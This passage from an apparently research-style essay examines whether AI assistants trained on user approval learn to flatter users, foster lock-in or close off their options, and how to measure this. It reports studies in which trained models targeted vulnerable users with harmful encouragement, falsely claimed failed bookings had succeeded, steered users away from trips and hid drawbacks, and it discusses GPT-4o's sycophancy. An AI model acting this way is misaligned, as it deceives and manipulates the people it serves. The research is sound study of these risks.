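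Kanwal and Tran also want the person's final self to endorse what happened, but this requirement does little to stop an assistant from closing off alternatives. They measure dissatisfaction by whether the final self would prefer a "readily available revision" of events. An assistant that closes off alternatives may leave fewer such revisions, so it could pass the test more easily. Kanwal and Tran leave open which parts of the past count as revisable, and counting the lost options would fix this problem.

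Another limit forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This rules out falsely telling a traveller that a booking is final. But if the traveller already believes that, the assistant's silence doesn't make the belief less accurate, so in its minimal form the limit allows some concealment. The proposal closest to the case for reversibility is that a system should preserve people's future options when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran state this proposal only in words and don't specify how unsure the system must be or how much an option is worth.

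Users could also try to steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this as a game in which users commit to a way of behaving and an algorithm responds in whatever way maximizes engagement. Users whose impulses conflict with their real interests can still get the algorithm to serve those interests, but only if they plan far enough ahead. A signal that takes some effort and brings no direct reward can make this easier. In the case of finality, travellers would have to give a low rating to a room they like so that the assistant doesn't give up the refund on the next trip. Few are likely to do that, since the people in Gilbert and Ebert's experiments did not expect finality to affect how much they liked something.

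## What users' ratings of AI assistants show

The formal argument shows what training on approval could reward. The evidence on what users do reward mostly concerns flattery, dependence and false beliefs, and very little concerns finality. Some of the best evidence comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

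Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when an assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot, for example. It is severe for value judgements when a user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, and for actions when a user hands over decisions in many areas of life.

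Having few options doesn't count as disempowerment on this definition. Even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. The paper did not try to measure whether AI narrows the range of actions open to people, and leaves that question for future work.

A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as pure coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a model that often confused "mild" with "moderate" could pass it, and many of the results depend on that distinction.

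Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. There were signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that actions had been in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

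### How users rated these conversations

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were positive. The table compares conversations with each kind of distortion to that average.

| What was distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
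|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The results for beliefs show that users can approve of an assistant that has harmed them. A false belief seems true to the person who holds it, so someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful to the assistant for helping to uncover it. The low ratings in the last column suggest that people don't always endorse what has happened to them, even when they can't undo it. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, which are hard to take back once read, and later came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

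However, the study identified distorted actions and value judgements largely by looking for expressions of regret. People who say they regret following an assistant's advice will tend to give it a thumbs-down. The study would probably miss someone who sent a similar message and later decided that it had been for the best, because they would express no regret. These people matter most for the finality effect, and the ratings can't show how many there are. The result for beliefs doesn't have this problem, because acting on a false belief is enough to count and most people who did so still held the belief.

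The above-average ratings for disempowerment *potential* are also hard to interpret. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply; someone going through a breakup might appreciate any attentive answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues did find similar patterns across subject areas, so the result isn't just due to people rating personal advice more warmly than code.

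Timing may explain a little of the higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. The comparison combines all the months, and these conversations became more common as the share of positive clicks rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. If the share of such conversations doubled steadily over the period, timing alone would put their approval about 0.7 percentage points above the average.

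Some of this approval may also be deserved. In one of the paper's invented examples, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to decide what they should do. One reply tells them to eat now and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The paper classes the first reply as disempowering, but a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored it higher. Many people would also prefer the first reply.

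That example comes from a test of whether a reward model favours disempowering replies in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. So even if users' clicks favour these conversations, a model trained on a broader set of judgements won't necessarily favour them, though this one didn't reliably discourage them either.

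### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can provide the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to different assistants. Most of these experiments have studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to talk to an assistant about a real conflict from their lives. Half got an assistant that endorsed what they had done, and the other half got one that disapproved.

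On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Two experiments with invented dilemmas gave similar results. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

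People may have rated the assistant that endorsed them higher partly because they disliked the other one's criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral assistant, explaining that people often took neutral replies as agreement. It is also unclear how much harm the flattery did in the live chats. Reddit users had judged the person in the invented dilemmas to be in the wrong, but nobody outside the chats judged the real conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

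In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels, and chose which to continue with. The flattering assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study, 391 people rated the flattering and neutral assistants about the same for practical advice. So the majority who preferred flattery did so for reasons other than the quality of the advice.

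The same paper followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than those who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. If it is real, an assistant can make people less satisfied with an alternative that remains fully open to them, and ratings of the assistant alone would show only that they felt better about the conversations.

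Users may not notice the flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell the two styles apart, and many who noticed a difference thought their own way of asking had caused it. Users who attribute the flattery to themselves are unlikely to rate the assistant lower for it.

Users' preferences also depend on the question they are asked. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked people which of two replies to a personal question they immediately preferred, and they tended to choose the original model's reply over a retrained version's. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's reply more often, though not by a clear majority.

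### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows how users' preferences can decide a launch. OpenAI says its training combines several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and how current its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, even a modest signal based on users' approval can change a model's behaviour by weakening whatever was restraining it.

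OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its launch tests tracked it. The general tests of behaviour looked good, and OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' approval than to its expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help against flattery that users come to regret, but not against a finality effect.

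### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of training a model on user approval, which wasn't possible with OpenAI's update. They trained a small model on simulated feedback alone, starting with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones from the updated model, and repeated the process. The experiments covered four kinds of task, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

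In one task, which resembled therapy, some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. When every user was like this, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% were, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were then no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data reduced the behaviour only a little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

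This targeting matters because people may react differently to finality, as satisficers and maximizers did in Shiner's poster experiment. A booking assistant trained on ratings might therefore learn to choose non-refundable bookings only for travellers who seem easy to please. Closing off alternatives could then raise its ratings even if the average effect of finality across all travellers were zero or negative.

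The researchers also let one model write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant that gave up a traveller's refund might similarly justify doing so as giving the traveller peace of mind, and that justification would be harder to dismiss because it might be partly true.

These results show what a model can learn in training when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would reward it, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The paper argues that this limitation matters less than it seems, since a tiny minority of such users was enough to produce the behaviour.

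### The closest results to closing off an option

None of these studies tested whether an assistant trained on approval learns to close off alternatives because people like outcomes more when they are final, though a few report closely related results.

In another task that Williams and colleagues designed, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model no longer learned to lie. Instead, it began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. So training taught the model to protect its rating by steering people away from an option. But the rating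 improved because users never learned about the error, and they didn't have to come to terms with losing a trip.

A third task is closer to how finality would work. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the model's later replies. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and push them to go ahead. As with a non-refundable booking, the model changed what happened to the user, which in turn changed the later rating. But the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation and call this setup unrealistic.

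Of these results, only Meta's comes from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the model most strongly optimized for heart reactions said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In one example, a model trained this way responded to a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. This didn't close off any alternatives, because users could still type another message, and there is no sign that anyone liked a conversation more because it was over.

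A direct test would have two parts. First, researchers could give the model in the booking task a refundable and a non-refundable fare, have simulated users rate non-refundable bookings half a point higher, and see whether the model learns to favour them during training. This would show how easily a model learns the strategy, but not whether real people rate non-refundable bookings higher, because the researchers would have built that difference into the simulated ratings. To find that out, they would have to give travellers otherwise identical bookings, randomly decide who can cancel, and compare how they rate the assistant afterwards.

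## How reliance on an assistant makes leaving costly

An alternative can also close gradually, without any single decision closing it. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for two years can cancel the subscription in a minute, but they may lose far more by leaving than they would have in the first week. Economists use the term "switching cost" for what a person loses or spends by switching. A high enough switching cost produces lock-in, even if the user never gave up a refund or missed a deadline.

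### Memory that stays behind

An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and preferred tone saves them from explaining these again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a conceptual paper without data, argues that people who leave lose this memory and have to teach a new system their preferences. It predicts that leaving will also be psychologically difficult when the memory includes intimate disclosures.

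For developers, part of the cost of leaving is financial. They usually pay a model's provider for the text they send, and a long conversation means sending a long history repeatedly. A provider that has recently processed the history can keep it in a cache and charge much less to read it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes 60 rounds of tests that compared a provider that had cached the histories with one that had not, using identical histories for both. The second provider charged about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 26 times as much for one of 200,000.

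Those ratios overstate the cost of switching. Most of the extra cost arises only once, because the new provider also caches the history after receiving it. Developers who switch pay more at first because they lose the old provider's cache discount. The new provider's first charge was still 44–47% lower than the old provider's charge without a cache.

Consumers don't seem to be stuck with one assistant either. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. People who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching cost (2.9 out of 5), yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's main users). If switching costs were the main reason people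 stick to one assistant, one would expect Gemini's users to be the most likely to divide their tasks. But the switching costs are users' own estimates, and many of those users have never tried to move two years of conversations.

### Work built around one product

A small law firm might connect an assistant to its files, write dozens of templates for it and train its staff to use them. To leave, the firm would have to redo and test all of this work. A provider that knows this can raise its prices, which economists call hold-up.

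*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) models a similar problem for developers who build on a platform for AI agents. They invest more when they expect to keep more of the return. In the model, the return they keep on each extra unit of effort is

*R* = *r*₀ + *x* + *μpq*,

where *r*₀ is a baseline and *x* is what the platform protects by promising not to change its fees or how it routes work. The last term is what developers could still earn elsewhere. It depends on how portable their work is (*p*) and how far other platforms recognise it (*q*), with *μ* setting the scale. If no other platform recognises the work, *q* is zero and even a perfect export protects nothing.

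AI may reduce this kind of lock-in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will do the work of migration, such as matching data formats and testing connections. Lock-in would then last only where a company holds context that users can't export, or where the people those users work with refuse to move. This is a prediction, but an assistant that can reorganise a law firm's work could probably also help the firm leave.

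### Skills that fade

Losing a skill makes it harder to manage without any assistant, but no harder to switch to a rival. For example, a programmer who has forgotten how to debug can change assistants but may be unable to stop using them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, when they were using AI for other patients. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would regain any lost skill if they stopped using AI.

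### Attachment to a companion

Users can find it hard to lose an assistant even when they keep their data. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the users who campaigned to get it back still had their accounts and past chats. They missed the particular way it responded, which an export file doesn't contain. The campaign shows how strong such attachment can be, but not how common it is.

Attachment could also make an assistant harder to leave by making the alternatives seem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. If that difference persisted and grew, users who left the assistant would find time with their friends less satisfying, even though their friends had not changed. The three-week experiment was too short to test this.

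### What staying reveals

Suppose a user's assistant will be worth 6 to them over the next year, a rival would be worth 8, and moving would cost 3. Moving would leave them with 5, so they sensibly stay and forgo an advantage of 2. In general, a user stays while

*a* < *c*,

where *a* is the rival's advantage and *c* is the switching cost. When this user renews, the company learns only that the rival is less than 3 points better for them. The length of the period matters too. Over three years the rival's advantage would add up to 6, and a single cost of 3 would be worth paying.

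Retention can rise while a product gets worse. If the rival's advantage is spread evenly between 0 and 5 points across users, and the switching cost is 3, 60% of them stay. If the company then makes the assistant half a point worse for everyone but raises the switching cost to 4, the rival's advantage ranges from 0.5 to 5.5 points, and 70% stay.

Measuring benefit directly doesn't help if we compare staying with what leaving is worth now. At first, staying is worth 1 point more to our user than leaving (6 against 5). After the change, it is worth 1.5 points more (5.5 against 4), because the company has made leaving worse by more than it has made the assistant worse. Compared with the original value of leaving, the user's benefit from staying has fallen from 1 point to 0.5.

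A high satisfaction score may mean that the assistant is good, or that the user has adapted to one they can't easily leave. If the higher switching cost produced a finality effect of 0.8, the user would rate the worse assistant at 6.3, up from 6. But the experiments on finality involved a definite moment when a choice became final, and someone who hasn't noticed that leaving has become hard has no reason to adapt to it. A higher switching cost also keeps unhappy users who would otherwise have left and stopped giving ratings, which lowers the average. Average ratings could therefore rise or fall as lock-in increases.

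### When the switching cost is something good

A switching cost can consist entirely of the value a user would lose by leaving. *The Memory Wars* (2025), an essay on AI memory, says that companies once mostly extracted value from users' data but now return some of that value by making interactions simpler. It argues that the same memory makes switching "feel like a cognitive amputation".

In the example, suppose the whole switching cost of 3 comes from losing the current assistant's memory of the user. Without that memory, the current assistant would be worth 3 and the rival 5. A rule that made every assistant forget its users would remove the switching cost, and the user would move to the rival, but they would then have 5 instead of the 6 they have now. If they could take the memory with them, they would have 8. So a high switching cost doesn't show that a company has harmed anyone, and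 the best remedy is usually to let users take the valuable part with them.

Some of that value also depends on commitment. Few people would spend a month teaching an assistant they planned to drop, and a company has less reason to give its assistant a good memory if rivals can copy the results. But portability can also encourage commitment, because people risk less when they put effort into something they can take elsewhere. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* adds that a platform promising to limit fees has to anticipate future circumstances, whereas portability still protects developers if the platform changes its prices or removes an unsafe integration.

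### Taking memory elsewhere

In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to download their personal data and to have one company send it directly to another. Downloads are now common, but direct transfers remain rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) from the Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies on moving data between services. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right covers what users provided and what the service observed, but not what the system inferred or generated. A user can therefore demand the messages they sent to an assistant, but perhaps not the conclusions it drew from them.

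The EU's Digital Markets Act puts further portability duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In its first review of the law, *DMA Review*, the European Commission proposed no revision but said it would assess whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already covers. ICLE, a think tank, points out that the law does not cover a standalone AI app that fits none of its categories, however important the app becomes. In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act includes portability duties, but they apply to social media services.

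Companies have been more eager to help users switch to their assistants than to help them leave. Google's *Make the switch* (March 2026) announced tools for importing memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini. Users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file, which can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. This competition helps users even if their current provider does little more than offer a download.

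Users import their memory into Claude by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it remembers and confirm that the list is complete. Users thus rely on the product they are leaving for a full list, which they can't easily check. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. It also says that users can't load an export into another personal Claude account, and that an employee's export leaves out the contents of uploaded files.

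Moving everything to a new assistant is not always wise. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that a full transfer puts records of a user's health scares and family arguments under a new company's terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology has built a tool, Selective Memory, that flags sensitive conversations so that users can leave them out. It runs on the user's device, but users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a more thorough solution, in which users would control a store of memory and could let different assistants draw on it.

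It is uncertain how much portability would change users' behaviour. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites evidence linking lower switching costs to more turnover and stronger competition, but also research disputing that the link always holds. In a simulation of competing recommender systems, *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) found that letting consumers take their profiles with them had little effect on how often they switched. Assistants may differ, because a new assistant probably takes longer to learn a user's working habits than a recommender takes to learn their taste in music. Import tools also cannot restore a skill the user has lost or reproduce an AI companion's manner.

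### Models that learn from the people they advise

Lock-in could also affect a population's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models pick up people's beliefs from data, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The population could end up confident in something false and hard to persuade otherwise.

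Their mathematical model has one AI advisor and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat what the AI tells them as independent evidence, although part of it is their own earlier opinion coming back. Let *λ*₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. The group never settles on the true value if

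(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which the weight of an old piece of evidence changes on each pass through the loop. If the factor is below 1, the old evidence fades and new measurements correct early mistakes, but if it is above 1, the old evidence gains weight until new measurements hardly count. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

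That low threshold may be less alarming than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, and that the model leaves out influences such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. The theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, so a group that settles on 10.01 when the answer is 10 counts as having locked in a false belief.

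Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert. The simulated people didn't know that this expert only summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they started divided around the midpoint and ended near 0.9. This convergence is not very surprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the topic.

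The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

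Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped at those dates. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. The messages also show only what people wrote about, not whether their beliefs were false or had become harder to change.

### A society that approves of its own values

Values are harder to correct than numerical estimates because there is no agreed measurement to check them against. Suppose an AI system shaped schooling, news and everyday advice so thoroughly that people came to endorse whatever values it started with. Later generations might be sincerely grateful for those values. The argument is that their gratitude wouldn't show the values were good, because they would have been just as grateful for different ones.

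Suppose a society's values are equally likely to be good or bad. If its people can still question those values, they might endorse good ones 95% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Their endorsement then raises the probability that the values are good from 50% to about 83%. If they would endorse either kind 95% of the time, even enthusiastic endorsement leaves the probability at 50%.

This reasoning doesn't discredit everyone's approval, even though every society brings up its children to share its values. Upbringing has rarely left people unable to dissent, and some people who grew up in slaveholding societies became abolitionists. Approval carries some weight wherever people can dissent and still often agree. The argument applies fully only to a society whose members can no longer dissent.

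Another objection is that some values, such as the rejection of slavery, deserve to be permanent. That may be right. The argument here is only that a society can't use its later approval to check whether its locked-in values are good, not that such values are bad. Before making its values permanent, a society would need some other reason for confidence, and it would give up the chance to discover and correct a mistake. Someone who thinks that values have no standard beyond what people endorse can deny that such a mistake is possible. But they would still have to say whether the endorsement that counts comes from people before or after the change, which is the same problem that Carroll and colleagues found with Bob.

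The consumer evidence doesn't establish that any society is heading toward locked-in values. A person who can't move their chat history can still change their mind about politics, and many Americans who use assistants already consult more than one. Locking in a society's values would take an influence that lasted for generations and left people with no other source of ideas. Whether that could happen depends on who controls advanced AI and how much competition and dissent survive, not on how hard it is to cancel a subscription.

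## How to measure approval without counting the effect of finality

Unlike a society whose values are locked in, a company that runs an AI assistant has a comparison group. Thousands of people book similar rooms every day, so the company can measure the effect of finality by varying only whether they can cancel.

### A randomized test

The best model is the poster experiment by Gilbert and Ebert, in which people found out whether they could undo their choice only after making it. A company shouldn't tell customers that a refundable room is non-refundable, or take away a right they have paid for, but it can add one. Suppose every traveller knowingly books a non-refundable room. The company then picks half of them at random and gives them the right to cancel until two days before arrival, at its own expense. The others keep their original terms. Both groups answer the same questions about the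 room a week later, while the first group can still cancel, and again after the stay. The later rating matters because companies often collect ratings at that point, and because the gap in the photography study persisted after the right to swap had ended.

Travellers who get a free right to cancel might give higher ratings out of gratitude, which would hide part of the finality effect. To offset this, the company could give everyone else a credit worth what the right costs it. If 5% of travellers would cancel a £200 room, that is £10 per traveller. The results would apply mainly to people who are willing to book a non-refundable room. To include others, the company could ask travellers to agree before booking that a draw will decide their terms, though those who don't win the right to cancel might then be disappointed.

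Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple approximation for the number of people each group needs:

*n* = 16/*d*²,

where *d* is the true standardized difference between the groups. With that many people, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* shows that the 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.68. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

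| True difference (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

These numbers refer to completed ratings. If only one traveller in five answers, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 2,000 travellers per group.

The company may also want to know whether the effect differs between maximizers and satisficers, or between rooms that travellers picked and rooms that the assistant picked. Detecting a difference as large as the effect itself takes about four times as many people, because each subgroup is half the sample and the test compares two differences. The larger study may be worth the expense, since opposite effects in two subgroups could cancel out in the average.

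### What can distort the comparison

People who drop out before giving a rating can bias a comparison between those who can reverse a choice and those who can't. Suppose a company books rooms for two groups of travellers, and only one group can cancel. In each group, 80 of every 100 travellers would rate the room 7 and the other 20 would rate it 3, for an average of 6.2. If finality adds 0.5 to everyone's rating, the group that can't cancel averages 6.7. In the other group, the 20 unhappy travellers cancel and never rate the room, so the average is 7. The company would conclude that finality lowers approval by 0.3, when it actually raises approval by 0.5.

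Gilbert and Ebert mention psychologist David Myers's similar point about marriage. Easier divorce should have raised the average satisfaction of married people, because the unhappiest couples could leave, yet satisfaction in the United States fell. Myers suggested that marriages may have become less satisfying because people could now end them.

The company should therefore ask everyone it assigned to a group, including people who cancelled, to rate the room they originally chose. If it reaches all but 3% of a group, the missing ratings could change that group's average by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

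People who leave can also distort the results in the opposite direction. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), the ostomy study that the Happier Lives Institute cites, began with 41 patients whose ostomy was reversible and 30 whose ostomy was permanent. Over six months, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group and rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group. By then, 13 patients had reported having their ostomy reversed, and the researchers left out ratings given after a reversal. The patients still waiting may have been those whose recovery had gone badly, which would lower the reversible group's average. The pattern was the same among the 33 patients with usable answers at both the start and the end, so a change in who answered is less likely to explain it. But this doesn't show how satisfied the patients with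 early reversals would have been.

Comparing customers who chose refundable rooms with customers who chose non-refundable ones can't replace the experiment, because choices reveal existing tastes, as in Chen and Risen's artifact. Fang and colleagues' four-week study of chatbot use, described in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), illustrates the problem. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

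Randomization doesn't stop the groups from learning different things afterwards. A traveller who can cancel has a reason to keep looking, and may find a quieter hotel at the same price. Their rating may then fall because of something the other group never learned. Similarly, Kirkebøen says in Science Norway that people tend to be more satisfied with a bottle of wine picked from three than with the same bottle picked from 100. The company could reduce the difference in what the groups know by showing both the same list of available hotels just before they rate their own. But it shouldn't correct for people dwelling on flaws they already knew about, because that may be how reversibility lowers approval.

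How often people use an undo button depends partly on how easy it is to find, so low use doesn't show that they are satisfied. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people supervised recorded runs of an AI agent through two interfaces, and the agent made the same scripted errors in both. Eleven people rolled back its work in the interface that displayed checkpoints and a rollback control, but only two did so in the one built around a chat window.

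The participants were also more satisfied with the interface that displayed the rollback control (5.66 against 4.95 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the agent more. This isn't strong evidence against a finality effect, because that interface also showed progress reports and let people edit the agent's goals, and because participants were rating the support they got while supervising, not something they had to keep.

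### Asking about the result and the assistant separately

People can like a result and still object to how the assistant produced it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five tasks. They trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65) when the task was sending an email to a professor, which they couldn't undo. Students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result as successful.

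The tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of finality. An email, for example, is visible to someone else as well as permanent. The students gave their ratings right after each task, so they had little time to come to terms with the results. But a single star rating would have mixed their approval of the email with their annoyance at the agent. A hotel company should ask separate questions about the room and the assistant, and then ask whether the traveller would switch to another room if switching were free.

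### Other signals

*What Social Media Teaches Us* also warns against treating endorsement, use and reported outcomes as interchangeable. Each signal a company could use has an advantage over an ordinary rating, but also its own bias.

| Signal | Advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Preference recorded beforehand | Nothing is final yet | People may not foresee the consequences, and may overvalue open options |
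| Delayed rating | False hopes and novelty have faded | Finality has had time to affect it |
| Rating by people who have seen both outcomes | They can compare | Memory and the order of the outcomes affect it |
| Reversal when reversing is cheap | People act on their opinion | Habit and hidden controls keep people where they are |
| Objective result | It doesn't depend on liking | It leaves out whatever nobody measured |

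Recording what people want before they choose can reveal influence that doesn't show up in their later ratings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and in some conditions an AI tried to persuade them. Their confidence that the book suited them was high and did not differ significantly between conditions. Confidence after choosing is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would have chosen the same book without the persuasion.

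Measuring approval after a delay can filter out temporary enthusiasm. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with an AI chatbot were much more willing to recommend the experience than a control group was (*d* = 0.86). Two weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.32. A company that relied on the first rating would have overestimated how much people would value the chatbot later.

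People who have experienced both outcomes can compare them, but they may misremember one. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 95 people who had a colostomy and 100 former patients whose normal bowel function had been surgically restored. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one. The paper suggests that former patients relied on a theory of what life with a colostomy must have been like. But current patients may also have rated it highly because they had adapted to it, so the survey can't show which group was right.

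Experience can also change people's preferences when nothing has become final. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they had not chosen the AI at first. A company could avoid some of this effect by showing people two complete trip plans in random order before it books either. They would know less about the trips than if they had taken them, but they would not yet be attached to one.

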